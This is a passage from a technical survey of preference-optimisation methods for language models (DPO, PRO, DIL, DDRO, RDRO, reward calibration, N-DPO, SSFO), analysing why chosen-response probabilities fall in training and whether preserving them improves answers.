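The constant −1/2 comes from the label and always pushes the margin wider. The term in brackets grows with the margin and would pull it back to zero if there were no label. This second term doesn't depend on which response won, so a loss could apply it to any two responses, including unlabelled ones. Standard DPO applies it only within labelled pairs, and according to Guo and colleagues, this is why DPO leaves the absolute probabilities undetermined.

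Applying the restoring term to all responses provably removes the ambiguity. At the optimum, if one exists, the ratio of a response's probability to its reference probability is the same value, C, for every unlabelled response. The ratio is above C for responses that annotators favoured and below C for those they disfavoured.

For a prompt with a single pair, this implies that the chosen response must gain probability. If C is 1 or more, the chosen response's ratio exceeds 1. If C is below 1, the rejected response and all the unlabelled ones have lost probability, so the chosen response must have gained it. With several favoured responses, some could still lose probability.

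Nobody can compute the restoring term for every possible response, so the practical method, PRO, groups all unlabelled responses into one "hyper response". Its probability is one minus the total probability of the labelled responses. When responses are long, this is almost exactly 1 under both the policy and the reference model. PRO's extra terms then effectively pull the reward of each labelled response towards zero, just as C2-DPO's logarithmic penalty pulls the sum of those rewards towards zero.

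In the version for preference pairs, a constant η sets the weight of the labelled responses relative to the hyper response. For one pair and η = 0.5, the calculated minimum of the loss is at rewards of about +0.53 for the chosen response and −0.53 for the rejected one. At β = 0.1, the chosen response therefore gains about 5.3 nats of log-probability and the rejected one loses the same amount. DPO's loss has no such minimum for a pair with a single label.

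The measured changes are in the predicted direction. Guo and colleagues report that PRO raised the probabilities of preferred responses whether the feedback consisted of preference pairs, single responses marked good or bad, or numerical scores. When they trained Pythia-6.9B on Anthropic's dialogues, DPO's answers became much longer and its win rate dropped, while PRO's answer length and win rate stayed close to their first measured values. With Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback, the best PRO model trained on preference pairs had a length-corrected win rate of 20.2% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 18.4% for the best DPO model. Their raw win rates were almost equal.

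## Can one objective raise accuracy and preserve the chosen probability?

PRO and C2-DPO add terms favouring policies that preserve the chosen response's probability. Several other recent methods instead adjust how strongly each training step raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected response.

### The disentanglement band

In their 2026 study of preference dynamics, Chen and colleagues write a general loss as L(z_w, z_l), where z_w and z_l are the policy's log-probabilities for the chosen and rejected responses. By the chain rule, gradient descent moves the parameters along

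a · s_w − b · s_l, where a = −∂L/∂z_w and b = ∂L/∂z_l.

This is called the incentive-score decomposition. The model and the two responses determine the gradients s_w and s_l, and the loss determines only the weights a and b. The decomposition covers DPO, SimPO, CPO and many other losses. It doesn't cover terms that depend on other responses, and methods that weight each token separately change s_w and s_l as well as a and b.

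For a small step, the chosen log-probability changes in proportion to a|s_w|² − b s_w·s_l, and the rejected one in proportion to a s_w·s_l − b|s_l|². Let θ be the angle between the gradients and suppose its cosine is positive, as it typically is. The chosen response then keeps or gains probability, and the rejected one doesn't gain any, when

cos θ · |s_l|/|s_w| ≤ a/b ≤ |s_l| / (|s_w| cos θ).

This range is the disentanglement band. In the earlier worked example, |s_w| is 1, |s_l| is 1.5 and the cosine is 0.9, so a/b must lie between 1.35 and 1.67. DPO's ratio is always 1, which is below the band. DPO-Shift has a ratio of 1/f, so it would need an f between 0.60 and 0.74 to fall within the band.

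Both responses lose probability when the ratio is below the band and gain probability when it is above. Chen and colleagues observed both patterns when they trained Pythia-410M. Under DPO, the ratio repeatedly dropped below the band and both probabilities fell, while under CPO it often reached or passed the upper edge and both rose. The joint rise is consistent with CPO's very low effective f.

The band is stricter than necessary if the aim is only to widen the margin while preserving the chosen response's probability. A step can do both even if the rejected response's probability rises slightly.

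### When the band closes

The upper edge of the band is 1/cos²θ times the lower edge, so the band narrows as the gradients' directions become more alike. The table keeps the gradient sizes at 1 and 1.5. Its last column compares a step at the centre of the band with a DPO step of the same length.

| Cosine | Lower edge | Upper edge | Margin growth compared with DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 3.00 | 94% |
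| 0.9 | 1.35 | 1.67 | 75% |
| 0.99 | 1.485 | 1.515 | 33% |
| 0.999 | 1.4985 | 1.5015 | 11% |

When the cosine is exactly 1, no balance of weights can widen the margin and preserve the chosen probability. The rejected gradient is then 1.5 times the chosen one, so any small change to the parameters moves the rejected log-probability 1.5 times as far as the chosen one, in the same direction. To widen the margin by 1 nat, training has to lower the chosen log-probability by 2 nats and the rejected one by 3. This holds for every objective, including those with terms for other responses, because it depends only on these two gradients.

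This is the strongest argument for a real limit, but it applies only while the gradients stay parallel. Chen and colleagues found cosines below 1 in practice, so one objective may be able to raise accuracy and preserve the chosen probability. However, the ratio has to be very precise when the gradients are nearly parallel.

### Losses that score each response separately

DPO's two weights are equal because its loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. A loss with a separate term for each response can change the weights independently. Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *On a Connection Between Imitation Learning and RLHF*, derived such losses by treating preference training as imitation. Their method, direct imitation learning (DIL), trains the policy to reproduce the distribution q of the chosen responses.

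If the policy succeeded, its ratio to the reference model, ρ = π/π_ref, would equal q/π_ref. Statisticians call a quotient of two distributions a density ratio and have many ways of estimating it from samples. One is to minimise the squared error:

½ · average under π_ref of (ρ − q/π_ref)² = ½ · average under π_ref of ρ² − average under q of ρ + a constant.

The chosen responses provide a sample for the average under q. For the average under π_ref, Xiao and colleagues use the rejected responses, which gives the loss for one pair:

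L = −ρ_w + ½ ρ_l².

This version is called LSIF, and two other error measures give versions called BCE and UKL. The substitution isn't exact because, if both responses come from the reference model, the rejected ones are the losers of comparisons and not a random sample. The target of the loss is then the ratio between the chosen and rejected distributions. No policy can match that ratio unless the two distributions are the same, because the policy's probabilities would otherwise add up to more than one.

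DPO also fits this framework, with a contrastive error measure. But that measure recovers the density ratio only up to a factor that can differ for each prompt, so the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses can both fall without changing DPO's loss.

The next table shows how the separate terms remove that freedom, and includes a related loss, DDRO. The last column gives a/b when both responses are 1 nat less likely than under the reference model.

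| Loss | Weight a | Weight b | a/b at the start | a/b after a joint fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | βσ(−M) | βσ(−M) | 1 | 1 |
| DIL, BCE version | 1/(1 + ρ_w) | ρ_l/(1 + ρ_l) | 1 | 2.7 |
| DIL, UKL version | 1 | ρ_l | 1 | 2.7 |
| DIL, LSIF version | ρ_w | ρ_l² | 1 | 2.7 |
| DDRO | 1 | ρ_l/(2 − ρ_l) | 1 | 4.4 |

All five losses start in the same direction when the policy is a copy of the reference model, so if DPO's first step lowers the probability of the chosen response, the other losses' first steps do too. But as both responses lose probability, the separate losses shift weight towards the chosen one, which counteracts the fall. In the worked example, a joint fall of about 0.3 nats is enough to bring any of the three DIL versions into the band. This fits Chen and colleagues' observation that the desired pattern often appears only after an early stage.

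The correction depends on the reference model. Each loss compares the chosen and rejected responses with the reference separately, so it can reflect a fall in both probabilities. That fall can cancel out in DPO's loss, which uses only the difference between the two comparisons. A reference model can therefore help preserve the chosen probability if the loss uses it for more than this difference.

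The weights can still be too small or too large. Under LSIF, a chosen response whose log-probability has fallen by 10 nats has a weight of 0.00005, so training does little to raise its probability again. A response that has gained 10 nats has a weight of about 22,000. BCE is less vulnerable to extreme values because it keeps both weights between 0 and 1.

Xiao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback and plotted the chosen and rejected likelihoods. They credit DIL with preventing the chosen likelihood from falling, but in the caption to their curves they claim only that it fell least among the methods, while the margin grew. The LSIF version of DIL scored 32.2% on GSM8K, compared with 21.8% for DPO and 28.1% before preference training. KTO, another loss with separate terms, scored higher, at 36.6%. They don't report reward accuracy, so the growing margin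 is the only evidence about preference accuracy.

### When separate terms become unstable

Rei Higuchi and Taiji Suzuki proposed DDRO in *Direct Density Ratio Optimization* (2025). The method assumes that the reference model's output is a fixed mixture of preferred and non-preferred responses. Under that assumption, the policy converges to the distribution of preferred responses as the data grow, even if preferences don't follow the Bradley–Terry model. Higuchi and Suzuki report results comparable to or better than DPO's on paired data.

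DDRO can be unstable because its weight on the rejected response, ρ_l/(2 − ρ_l), grows without limit as ρ_l approaches 2. The weight is 1 at the start of training and 19 when ρ_l reaches 1.9. For a rejected response of 200 tokens, ρ_l reaches 2 if the average token becomes just 0.35% more likely.

Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues (2026), in *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment*, describe the resulting gradient spikes. They point out that DDRO's practical version passes each loss term through another function to suppress the spikes, which invalidates the proof of convergence. Their alternative, RDRO, estimates a ratio that can't exceed 1/α, where α is the assumed share of preferred responses. Its weights are

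a = 1 − (1 + α) ρ_w/(1 + ρ_w) and b = (1 − α) ρ_l/(1 + ρ_l).

Both stay bounded. The weight a reaches zero when ρ_w is 1/α, so if α is 1/2, training stops raising the probability of a chosen response once it is twice the probability under the reference model.

Bounded weights make training steadier but don't ensure better answers. RDRO needs only individual responses marked as good or bad. On one such dataset, it scored 17.3% on length-controlled AlpacaEval with Llama-3-8B, and DDRO scored 15.7%. On another, the two methods were about equal. Takahashi and colleagues also trained DPO on the paired version of the second dataset. With Llama-3-8B, RDRO scored 17.1% and DPO 16.0%, but with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, RDRO scored 8.8% and DPO 12.4%.

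### Reward calibration

A loss with the wrong balance can also receive a correction from outside. Chen and colleagues call their method reward calibration and apply it to existing losses without changing their formulas. At each step, it

- calculates the weights a and b for the loss in use;
- measures the sizes of the two gradients, using only the parameters nearest the output to save time;
- sets the target ratio to |s_l|/|s_w|, which is the centre of the band on a logarithmic scale;
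- computes k, the square root of the target ratio divided by the current a/b;
- multiplies the gradient through the chosen log-probability by k and divides the one through the rejected log-probability by k.

A stop-gradient operation makes this possible. The method replaces z_w with k · z_w + (1 − k) · z_w and treats the second z_w as a constant when computing the gradient. The value stays the same, but its derivative with respect to z_w becomes k.

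For DPO in the worked example, the target ratio is 1.5 and k is about 1.22. Per unit of DPO's weight, the chosen log-probability then changes by +0.12 instead of −0.35, the rejected one by −0.18 instead of −0.90, and the margin by +0.31 instead of +0.55. This update has the same direction as DPO-Shift's with f = 2/3. But calibration does not change the value of the loss, so a pair's weight still depends on its true reward margin, not a shifted one.

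The practical version uses running averages because the sizes and weights vary greatly from batch to batch. This weakens the guarantee for individual pairs. If the average size ratio is 1.5 but one pair has a ratio of 1.8 and a cosine of 0.9, that pair's band runs from 1.62 to 2.00, so a calibrated ratio of 1.5 would still lower the probability of its chosen response. The method also clips the correction, but this doesn't fix the problem because it centres the permitted range on the averaged size ratio.

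Calibration adds little training time. It increased the time to train Mistral-7B with small adapters from 11 hours to about 11.4, and the time to train all parameters of Pythia-410M from 50 minutes to 59.

### What calibration changed

On Pythia-2.8B, calibration kept the ratio inside the band for more of the training run. The chosen responses kept their probability more often, and the margins continued to grow. With CPO on Mistral-7B, the probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses still fell during short intervals, even though the ratio was mostly inside the band.

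The next table gives average benchmark scores with and without calibration. The Pythia averages cover four tests of knowledge and reasoning, and the other averages also include two mathematics tests.

| Loss | Pythia-2.8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 26.91 → 28.77 | 24.26 → 36.44 | 44.80 → 45.28 |
| SimPO | 26.54 → 28.84 | 36.36 → 36.37 | 45.52 → 45.78 |
| CPO | 29.17 → 29.53 | 35.86 → 36.25 | 45.30 → 45.31 |
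| DIL, BCE version | 28.30 → 28.72 | 36.39 → 36.34 | 43.72 → 45.05 |
| DIL, LSIF version | 27.36 → 28.78 | 36.23 → 36.38 | 45.12 → 45.35 |
| DDRO | 29.63 → 28.28 | 16.53 → 36.34 | 45.25 → 45.20 |

Calibration raised DPO's score on Mistral by 12 points, but almost all of that gain only made up for a failed training run. It brought the score back to roughly the baseline of 36.13, which is apparently the score of the model before preference training. DPO without calibration scored 36.84 when trained for two epochs instead of one.

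The failed run has exactly the same scores as the failed DDRO run on three benchmarks, including 22.70% on ARC, a multiple-choice science test on which guessing would give about 25%. Yet it solved 37.6% of the GSM8K problems, slightly more than the baseline, while the DDRO run solved none. A model that had collapsed into guessing shouldn't be able to do that, so the evaluation or the table may contain an error. DPO also didn't collapse in the Mistral experiment by Xiao and colleagues, where it scored 61.26% on ARC.

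Most of the other changes on the two larger models are too small to interpret. If the reported standard errors are independent, the difference between two averages has an uncertainty of about one point. These runs also trained only small adapters, at learning rates of 3 × 10⁻⁷ and 5 × 10⁻⁷, compared with 10⁻⁴ for Pythia-2.8B, so the models may have changed very little with or without calibration.

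The Pythia results are more informative. DPO and SimPO gained about two points, more than twice the uncertainty of about 0.8. Calibrated DPO had a win rate of 70.56% against the uncalibrated baseline on AlpacaEval 2 prompts, with DeepSeek V3.2 as judge. The win rate was 51.43% for the BCE version of DIL, which was already better balanced.

Separate terms alone don't guarantee the desired pattern. With DDRO on Pythia-2.8B, the ratio was visibly outside the band, and the probabilities didn't follow that pattern. But this run had the highest benchmark average of any loss in the table for that model, and calibration lowered that average by 1.35 points. Chen and colleagues track margins and likelihoods but don't report reward accuracy, so their evidence that calibration preserves accuracy is indirect.

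### Adjusting the push against the rejected response

*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) adjusts the balance for each pair by reducing the rejected response's contribution when that response is already so unlikely that pushing its probability down further risks the squeezing effect. The reduction applies inside the margin, so it also slows the decline in the pair's weight and lets training keep raising the chosen response's probability.

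*ACPO* does something similar for models that process both images and text. Its loss has the same form as DPO-Shift's, but a formula sets the factor f during training:

f = (r_w − τ)/r_l, with τ = 0.1 · (|y_w| + |y_l|).

Here r_w and r_l are the two rewards, |y| is a response's length in tokens, and τ is a target for the reward margin. The implementation keeps f between 0.3 and 0.95. Once r_l is negative and the margin exceeds the target, f falls, which should weaken the push to lower the rejected response's probability before it lowers the chosen response's probability too.

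This relief comes very late for long responses. Whenever f is between its limits, the shifted margin r_w − f · r_l equals τ, so the pair's weight is σ(−τ). If the two responses total 200 tokens, τ is 20 and the weight is two billionths, so training on that pair has practically stopped by then. With 20 tokens, τ is 2 and the weight is 0.12, so the mechanism can matter for short answers. The formula also sets f to its lower limit of 0.3 when the rejected reward is positive and the chosen one is below the target. That may protect the chosen response early in training, before the rejected response has lost probability.

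The experiments used InternVL3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters and about 320,000 preference pairs that the developers have not released. DPO ended with an average chosen reward of about +2 and a rejected reward of about −25. ACPO ended with about +10 and −20, so its margin was 30 instead of 27. ACPO therefore preserved more chosen probability without reducing the margin. Under DPO, the chosen reward fell from an early peak, but its final value of +2 means that the chosen responses were still more likely than under the reference model.

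On POPE, a test of whether a model reports objects that aren't in an image, the 14-billion-parameter model scored 88.48 before preference training, 86.89 after DPO and 89.22 after ACPO. DPO-Shift with f = 0.95 reached 89.00, though its chosen responses gained about half as much reward as ACPO's.

### Holding the pair's total constant

*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* adds a penalty to length-normalised DPO and to SimPO, which gives N-DPO and N-SimPO. Write p̄ for a response's probability raised to the power 1/|y|, which is the geometric mean of its token probabilities. The penalty is

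λ · [ log( (p̄_w + p̄_l) / (p̄_w,ref + p̄_l,ref) ) ]².

The penalty is zero when the two averages have the same sum as under the reference model. If both start at 0.4, the policy can move to 0.5 and 0.3 without a penalty, but moving to 0.3 and 0.3 incurs one. This is similar to C2-DPO's constraint, but it uses length-normalised values because whole-response probabilities would be far too small to work with. The penalty means that N-SimPO needs a reference model, unlike SimPO.

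The penalty also changes the ratio a/b. When the total has fallen, the penalty's gradient raises the probabilities of both responses, which adds to a and subtracts from b. This effect is weak at first and grows only as DPO's own gradient shrinks. With β = 3 and λ = 0.025, the settings for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the ratio is about 1.1 at a reward margin of 3 and 3.5 at a margin of 6. These figures assume that the responses have equal lengths, the reference gives them equal probabilities, and the total has fallen by a quarter.

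The stable chosen likelihoods mentioned earlier come from N-DPO's training curves for that Llama model. Adding the penalty to SimPO had a different effect, leaving the chosen likelihoods about the same as under SimPO alone but lowering the rejected ones much further.

The table gives reward accuracy on held-out UltraFeedback pairs and the average change, in percentage points, on seven benchmarks of knowledge and common sense.

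| Training | Llama-3.1-8B accuracy | Llama-3.1-8B benchmarks | OLMo-7B accuracy | OLMo-7B benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 74.71% | −3.25 | 71.12% | −1.58 |
| N-DPO | 77.20% | +3.04 | 73.26% | +0.72 |
| SimPO | 76.22% | +1.14 | 60.19% | −0.73 |
| N-SimPO | 75.81% | +3.69 | 65.05% | −4.81 |

The Llama result is the most direct evidence that one objective can raise accuracy and preserve the probability of the chosen response. N-DPO preserved that probability, and its reward accuracy on HelpSteer2 was 75.00%, compared with 68.23% for DPO. On Anthropic's dialogues, its accuracy was slightly lower than DPO's, at 58.73% compared with 59.55%.

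The size of the gain is less certain. The evaluation used length-normalised rewards, which N-DPO optimises and ordinary DPO does not, so the comparison favours N-DPO. SimPO also trains on length-normalised values, and adding the penalty to it left Llama's accuracy almost unchanged. A separate comparison of penalty strengths gives 79.05% for N-DPO at the same λ, which differs from the earlier figure by nearly as much as N-DPO's lead over DPO. It is safer to conclude that the penalty did not reduce accuracy.

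Length normalisation may also account for some of the other benefits. Compared with setting λ to zero, the penalty added between 0.7 and 1.9 points on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2. There are no likelihood curves for the version with λ at zero, so we can't tell how much of the protection came from the penalty. On benchmarks, N-DPO did better than DPO for all three models, including Mistral, where the average fell by 0.98 points with N-DPO and 2.80 with DPO. N-SimPO did worse than SimPO on Mistral and OLMo.

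### A few tokens carry most of the fall

The same study measured how much each token's log-probability changed. After DPO on Llama, most tokens had moved by less than 2.5 nats, but the worst-affected token in a response had typically lost about 10 nats. N-DPO reduced these extreme losses and left the overall distribution largely unchanged. Large losses on a few tokens help explain how DPO can improve a model's answers while making the chosen responses much less likely.

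The concentration is clearer in the counts for the other two models. In these counts, outliers are tokens that lost more than 2 nats, or a smaller set if that would include over 5% of all tokens.

| Model | Training | Average change per token | Share of outliers | Average change of outliers | Largest fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | DPO | −0.30 | 4.9% | −4.09 | −22.6 |
| Mistral-7B | N-DPO | −0.48 | 5.0% | −6.02 | −40.3 |
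| OLMo-7B | DPO | −0.16 | 1.8% | −5.90 | −57.4 |
| OLMo-7B | N-DPO | −0.38 | 5.0% | −4.55 | −27.9 |

For both models, the number of outlier tokens multiplied by their average change equals about 68% of the net fall under DPO. Many of these tokens are ordinary, such as full stops, line breaks and "the", so some of the fall may reflect changes in formatting or phrasing rather than a loss of the response's content.

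*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* attributes the outliers to gradients that are inversely proportional to a token's probability, so that very unlikely tokens dominate. This overstates the effect. An unlikely token does have a larger gradient than a likely one, but the gradient at the token's own logit is 1 minus its probability, so it never exceeds 1.

The token counts also limit what we can conclude from the Llama curves. On Mistral and OLMo, the average token lost more probability under N-DPO than under DPO, and on Mistral the outliers were also worse. Over a 200-token response, Mistral's average drop would total 96 nats under N-DPO and 59 under DPO. N-DPO's learning rate was about three times DPO's on all three models, which may explain the larger changes. Comparing the methods at equal learning rates, or at equal reward margins, would test the penalty better.

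## Does preserving the chosen probability lead to better answers?

People who use a language model see its answers, not the probabilities it assigns to responses in a training set. A higher chosen probability or ranking accuracy therefore matters only if the answers also improve. Sometimes they do, but the relationship is weak and reverses with enough training.

### Ranking accuracy and win rate

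Chen and colleagues made the earliest direct comparison of ranking accuracy and win rate in a 2024 study of preference rankings. They trained Pythia-2.8B, a small model by the standards of the time, for one epoch with DPO on Anthropic's dialogues. They measured ranking accuracy during training and had GPT-4 judge 500 answers to prompts from the training data. At first, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together. As the model's weights moved further from their starting values, ranking accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell. The test loss was still falling at that point, so it did not reveal the drop in win rate.

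In a second experiment, they varied the strength of the reference term with a factor γ:

L = −log σ( β · (policy margin − γ · reference margin) ).

The parameter γ sets the strength of the reference term in the loss. The loss is DPO when γ is 1 and uses no reference model when γ is 0. Models were trained at nine values of γ from 0 to 2. Ranking accuracy and win rate rose and fell together when the reference term was strong, but diverged in models that had moved further from the reference model.

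The factor γ changes which pairs training concentrates on. If the reference model favours the rejected response by 20 nats and β is 0.1, the pair's starting weight is 0.88 when γ is 0, 0.50 when γ is 1 and 0.12 when γ is 2. A small γ therefore gives the most weight to pairs the reference model ranks wrongly, and correcting those requires large changes to the model. Chen and colleagues suspect that pushing the margin too far damages the writing ability the model acquired in pre-training.

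With 500 judgements, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 2 points, so small differences between these models mean little. The experiments also used only one model and one dataset, but later work found similar patterns elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports consistent over-optimisation with DPO and two related losses in models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters. When Liu and colleagues trained Mistral 7B with different values of β, the DPO model with the highest ranking accuracy had the lowest answer quality. *AMaPO* (2025) still treats ranking accuracy as a predictor of later performance, but only within a certain range of KL divergence, and cites the 2024 experiments for this limit.

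Limiting the fall in chosen probability doesn't guarantee better answers. In the four-epoch test by Pipano and colleagues, SquaredPO avoided most of the damage DPO caused but barely improved on the starting model.

### How high should the chosen probability be?

Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, directly tested how the chosen probability relates to answer quality. They trained two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, using DPO, IPO and a hinge loss with six settings each. Their two datasets were UltraFeedback and a set of over 100,000 pairs on subjects including conversation, code and safety. They then used a reward model to compare the trained models' answers to 433 prompts with answers from other models, such as GPT-3.5-Turbo.

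A higher chosen probability did not consistently lead to better answers. When Shi and colleagues plotted answer quality against the average log-probability of the chosen responses, a quadratic curve had about a quarter less error than a straight line for both model sizes. A quadratic can never fit worse than a line, and checkpoints from the same run aren't independent, so this is only moderate evidence that answers are best at an intermediate probability. Larger margins didn't reliably help either. With DPO and IPO, very large margins were associated with worse answers after about 1,000 steps.

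One explanation for the pattern is a trade-off between factual recall and varied output. Models that gave the chosen responses a higher probability generally recalled facts better on two question-answering datasets. A slightly lower probability went with more varied output and better answers to open-ended prompts. The average probability can also fall because a few tokens, such as full stops and line breaks, become less likely, a change a reader might hardly notice.

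Shi and colleagues propose two warning signs that too much probability has moved away from the chosen responses. One is falling entropy among the ten most likely next tokens. For example, if the chosen token has a probability of 0.8 and one alternative has 0.2, the entropy is 0.72 bits. If training moves them to 0.5 each, the entropy rises to 1 bit, and the chosen token is still likely. If it moves them to 0.1 and 0.9, the entropy falls to 0.47 bits because most of the probability is now on the alternative. The other sign is a fall in the total probability of the ten most likely tokens, which makes the output more random and can cause a model to switch languages mid-answer. Both signs give some information about where the probability has gone, which the chosen probability alone can't provide.

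Shi and colleagues measure quality by a "win probability", which they calculate from the difference between two reward scores rather than by counting wins. A model whose answers score 0.2 higher on every prompt would therefore win every comparison but have a win probability of only 55%. A reward model may also favour the same features as the preference labels, in which case its scores partly measure how well training fitted those labels.

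### When refusals lose probability

The clearest case of harm comes from Razin and colleagues, who tried to make Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse unsafe requests more often. Both models already refused most such requests. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt from SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not, and refusals counted as better. If both or neither were refusals, a reward model chose between them.

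DPO was intended to make the models refuse more often, but it made them refuse less. On the training prompts, Gemma's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Refusal rates on held-out prompts dropped by similar amounts. The loss fell throughout training, so the problem could not be detected from the loss alone.

For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. These pairs resemble the earlier example of "No" over "Never", where the difference between two negative answers pointed towards "Yes". Training on them teaches the model which wording to prefer, but not that refusing is better than complying, so compliant answers can gain probability when both refusals lose it.

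Razin and colleagues call a fall in the chosen probability "benign" if the probability shifts to responses about as good as the chosen one, and "catastrophic" if it shifts to much worse ones. They think the fall may often be benign in general instruction training, where DPO usually improves models.

They then tried three remedies:

- adding a supervised term for the chosen response to the loss;
- training on a separate set of responses that people had labelled;
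- keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores, and so the least similar responses.

All three prevented the drop in refusals. Filtering raised the refusal rate more than the supervised term did. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results, but refusals fell again when more were kept. On the human-labelled data, the probability of the chosen responses rose.

The supervised term improved behaviour, which is direct evidence that preserving the chosen response's probability can help. Filtering also worked, but there is more than one possible explanation. Pairs with one refusal and one compliant answer tended to have low CHES scores, so the filter also favoured pairs whose labels reflected the intended behaviour. A filter that kept all refusal-compliance pairs, whatever their scores, might work too.

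Training only on pairs with two refusals lowered the refusal rate, as the theory predicts. Training only on pairs with two compliant answers also lowered it, but this result is less informative because the chosen responses were compliant.

### When the fall makes answers better

A fall in the chosen probability can also be useful. *SSFO* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained models to rely on a supplied document when it conflicts with what they memorised in pre-training. For each question, the model wrote one answer with the document, which became the chosen response, and one without it, which became the rejected response. About 800 such pairs were enough, with no human labels.

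During DPO training, the chosen and rejected answers both lost probability even when the model was given the document, yet its new answers followed the document more closely. Tang and colleagues argue that the chosen answer mixed material from the document with memorised material. On their account, training against the rejected, memorised answer also made the memorised parts of the chosen answer less likely, and the probability moved to words from the document.

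The test for this was MemoTrap, which asks for a well-known saying with an unusual ending. One prompt asks for a quote that begins "If you want a thing done right, do it" and ends in "right" instead of the usual "yourself". After training, the requested word became more likely and the usual one less likely, with a correlation of −0.58 between the two changes. The probabilities of other words hardly changed.

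A second version, SSFO-λ, encourages the fall in probability by multiplying the rejected response's reward by a factor λ above 1. This is the DPO-Shift loss with f above 1. An f of just 1.05 made Llama 3-8B produce unreadable text, but Tang and colleagues raised λ to 1.5 without such a collapse, possibly because their much smaller dataset gave the loss less time to lower the probability of both responses.

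The table gives accuracy on three tests, and its last column gives the share of long answers that GPT-4 judged faithful to the document. In NQ-Swap, the document contradicts the answer a model has probably memorised.

| Model | Training | NQ-Swap | MemoTrap | NQ-Open | Faithful long answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None | 73.5% | 73.6% | 80.2% | 59.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | SSFO | 81.2% | 76.3% | 84.4% | 71.4% |
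| Llama-3-8B | SSFO-λ | 82.8% | 78.4% | 85.7% | 72.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 79.4% | 54.2% | 82.3% | 41.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | SSFO | 84.2% | 57.7% | 83.9% | 54.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | SSFO-λ | 84.9% | 60.8% | 84.5% | 62.8% |
| Mistral-7B | None | 67.8% | 34.3% | 79.1% | 52.1% |
| Mistral-7B | SSFO | 86.7% | 37.2% | 87.5% | 80.6% |
| Mistral-7B | SSFO-λ | 85.5% | 46.9% | 90.3% | 88.1% |

The gains are large, but the accuracy measure counts an answer as correct if any part of it matches the reference answer, which favours models that copy long passages. In an example that Tang and colleagues present as a success, the trained model answers a question about cultural imperialism by repeating the document's definition almost word for word. Llama's score on a separate instruction-following test hardly changed, so the training apparently did little damage to its general abilities.

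The experiments show that answers can improve while the chosen probability falls, but they don't show that the fall was necessary. Tang and colleagues varied λ only from 1 upwards, so they didn't test values that would protect the chosen response. A larger λ also strengthens the push against memorised answers, which could improve the results by itself.

### What decides whether the fall does harm?

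Tang and colleagues suggest that the fall in the chosen response's probability is harmful when that response is "golden", such as a careful human answer, and can be useful when it is only "silver", such as the model's own imperfect attempt. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes experiments that varied the quality of only one response in each pair. The quality of the chosen response affected the result much more than that of the rejected response.

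But this distinction doesn't explain the refusal experiment, where the chosen responses were also the model's own and the fall still did serious harm. A better explanation is how the two responses in a pair differed. In SSFO, they differed in their use of a document, which was the trait Tang and colleagues wanted. In most of the refusal pairs, both responses already had the desired trait, so the difference between them had little to do with it.

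The effect of preserving the chosen probability also depends on how many other good responses exist. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several studies in which DPO made models worse at mathematics and reasoning, and notes that such problems have few correct responses. When a good summary becomes less likely, another good summary may become more likely in its place, but the probability lost by a correct proof is more likely to go to a wrong one. By this reasoning, methods that preserve the chosen response's probability should help most in mathematics.

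### Twenty variants on one benchmark

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) reports the broadest test of that prediction, a comparison of DPO with 19 variants. Li trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model five times with each loss, on pairs of the model's own answers to grade-school mathematics problems from GSM8K. The table gives accuracy on the test problems for some of the losses. The p-value is the probability of a difference from DPO at least as large as the one observed if the loss and DPO were equally good.

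| Loss | Accuracy | Difference from DPO, in points | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.89% | +4.12 | 0.013 |
| DPO-Positive | 53.62% | +3.85 | 0.019 |
| IPO | 52.36% | +2.59 | 0.061 |
| CPO | 51.43% | +1.67 | 0.219 |
| DPO | 49.76% | – | – |
| FocalPO | 47.04% | −2.73 | 0.169 |
| SimPO | 38.23% | −11.54 | below 0.0001 |

With 19 comparisons, about one p-value should fall below 0.05 by chance. Li therefore applied a Bonferroni correction, dividing 0.05 by 19 to get a threshold of 0.0026. Only SimPO's p-value fell below this threshold, and SimPO did worse than DPO. Li concludes that developers can safely use plain DPO.

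The results for methods that protect the chosen response are more encouraging than this conclusion suggests. ORPO, CPO and DPO-Positive all did better than DPO. Without the correction, the 95% confidence interval for ORPO's advantage runs from about 1 to 7 points. The corrected test could easily have missed an advantage of that size. If accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, the true difference must be about 7 points for five runs per loss to have an 80% chance of passing the threshold. Li's claim that the design could detect differences of 1 point is far too optimistic.

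It is also unclear what the variation between runs measures. Because of a software bug, the random seed did not change the order of the training data, and for 12 of the 20 loss functions, the final training loss was identical in all five runs. Yet accuracy varied between runs for every loss function, even with an evaluation that always chose the most likely token. Li later fixed the bug and retrained five methods three times each. In that rerun, IPO beat DPO by 3.2 points, with standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.6. The rerun did not include ORPO or DPO-Positive.

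### Unequal tuning, small models and answer formats

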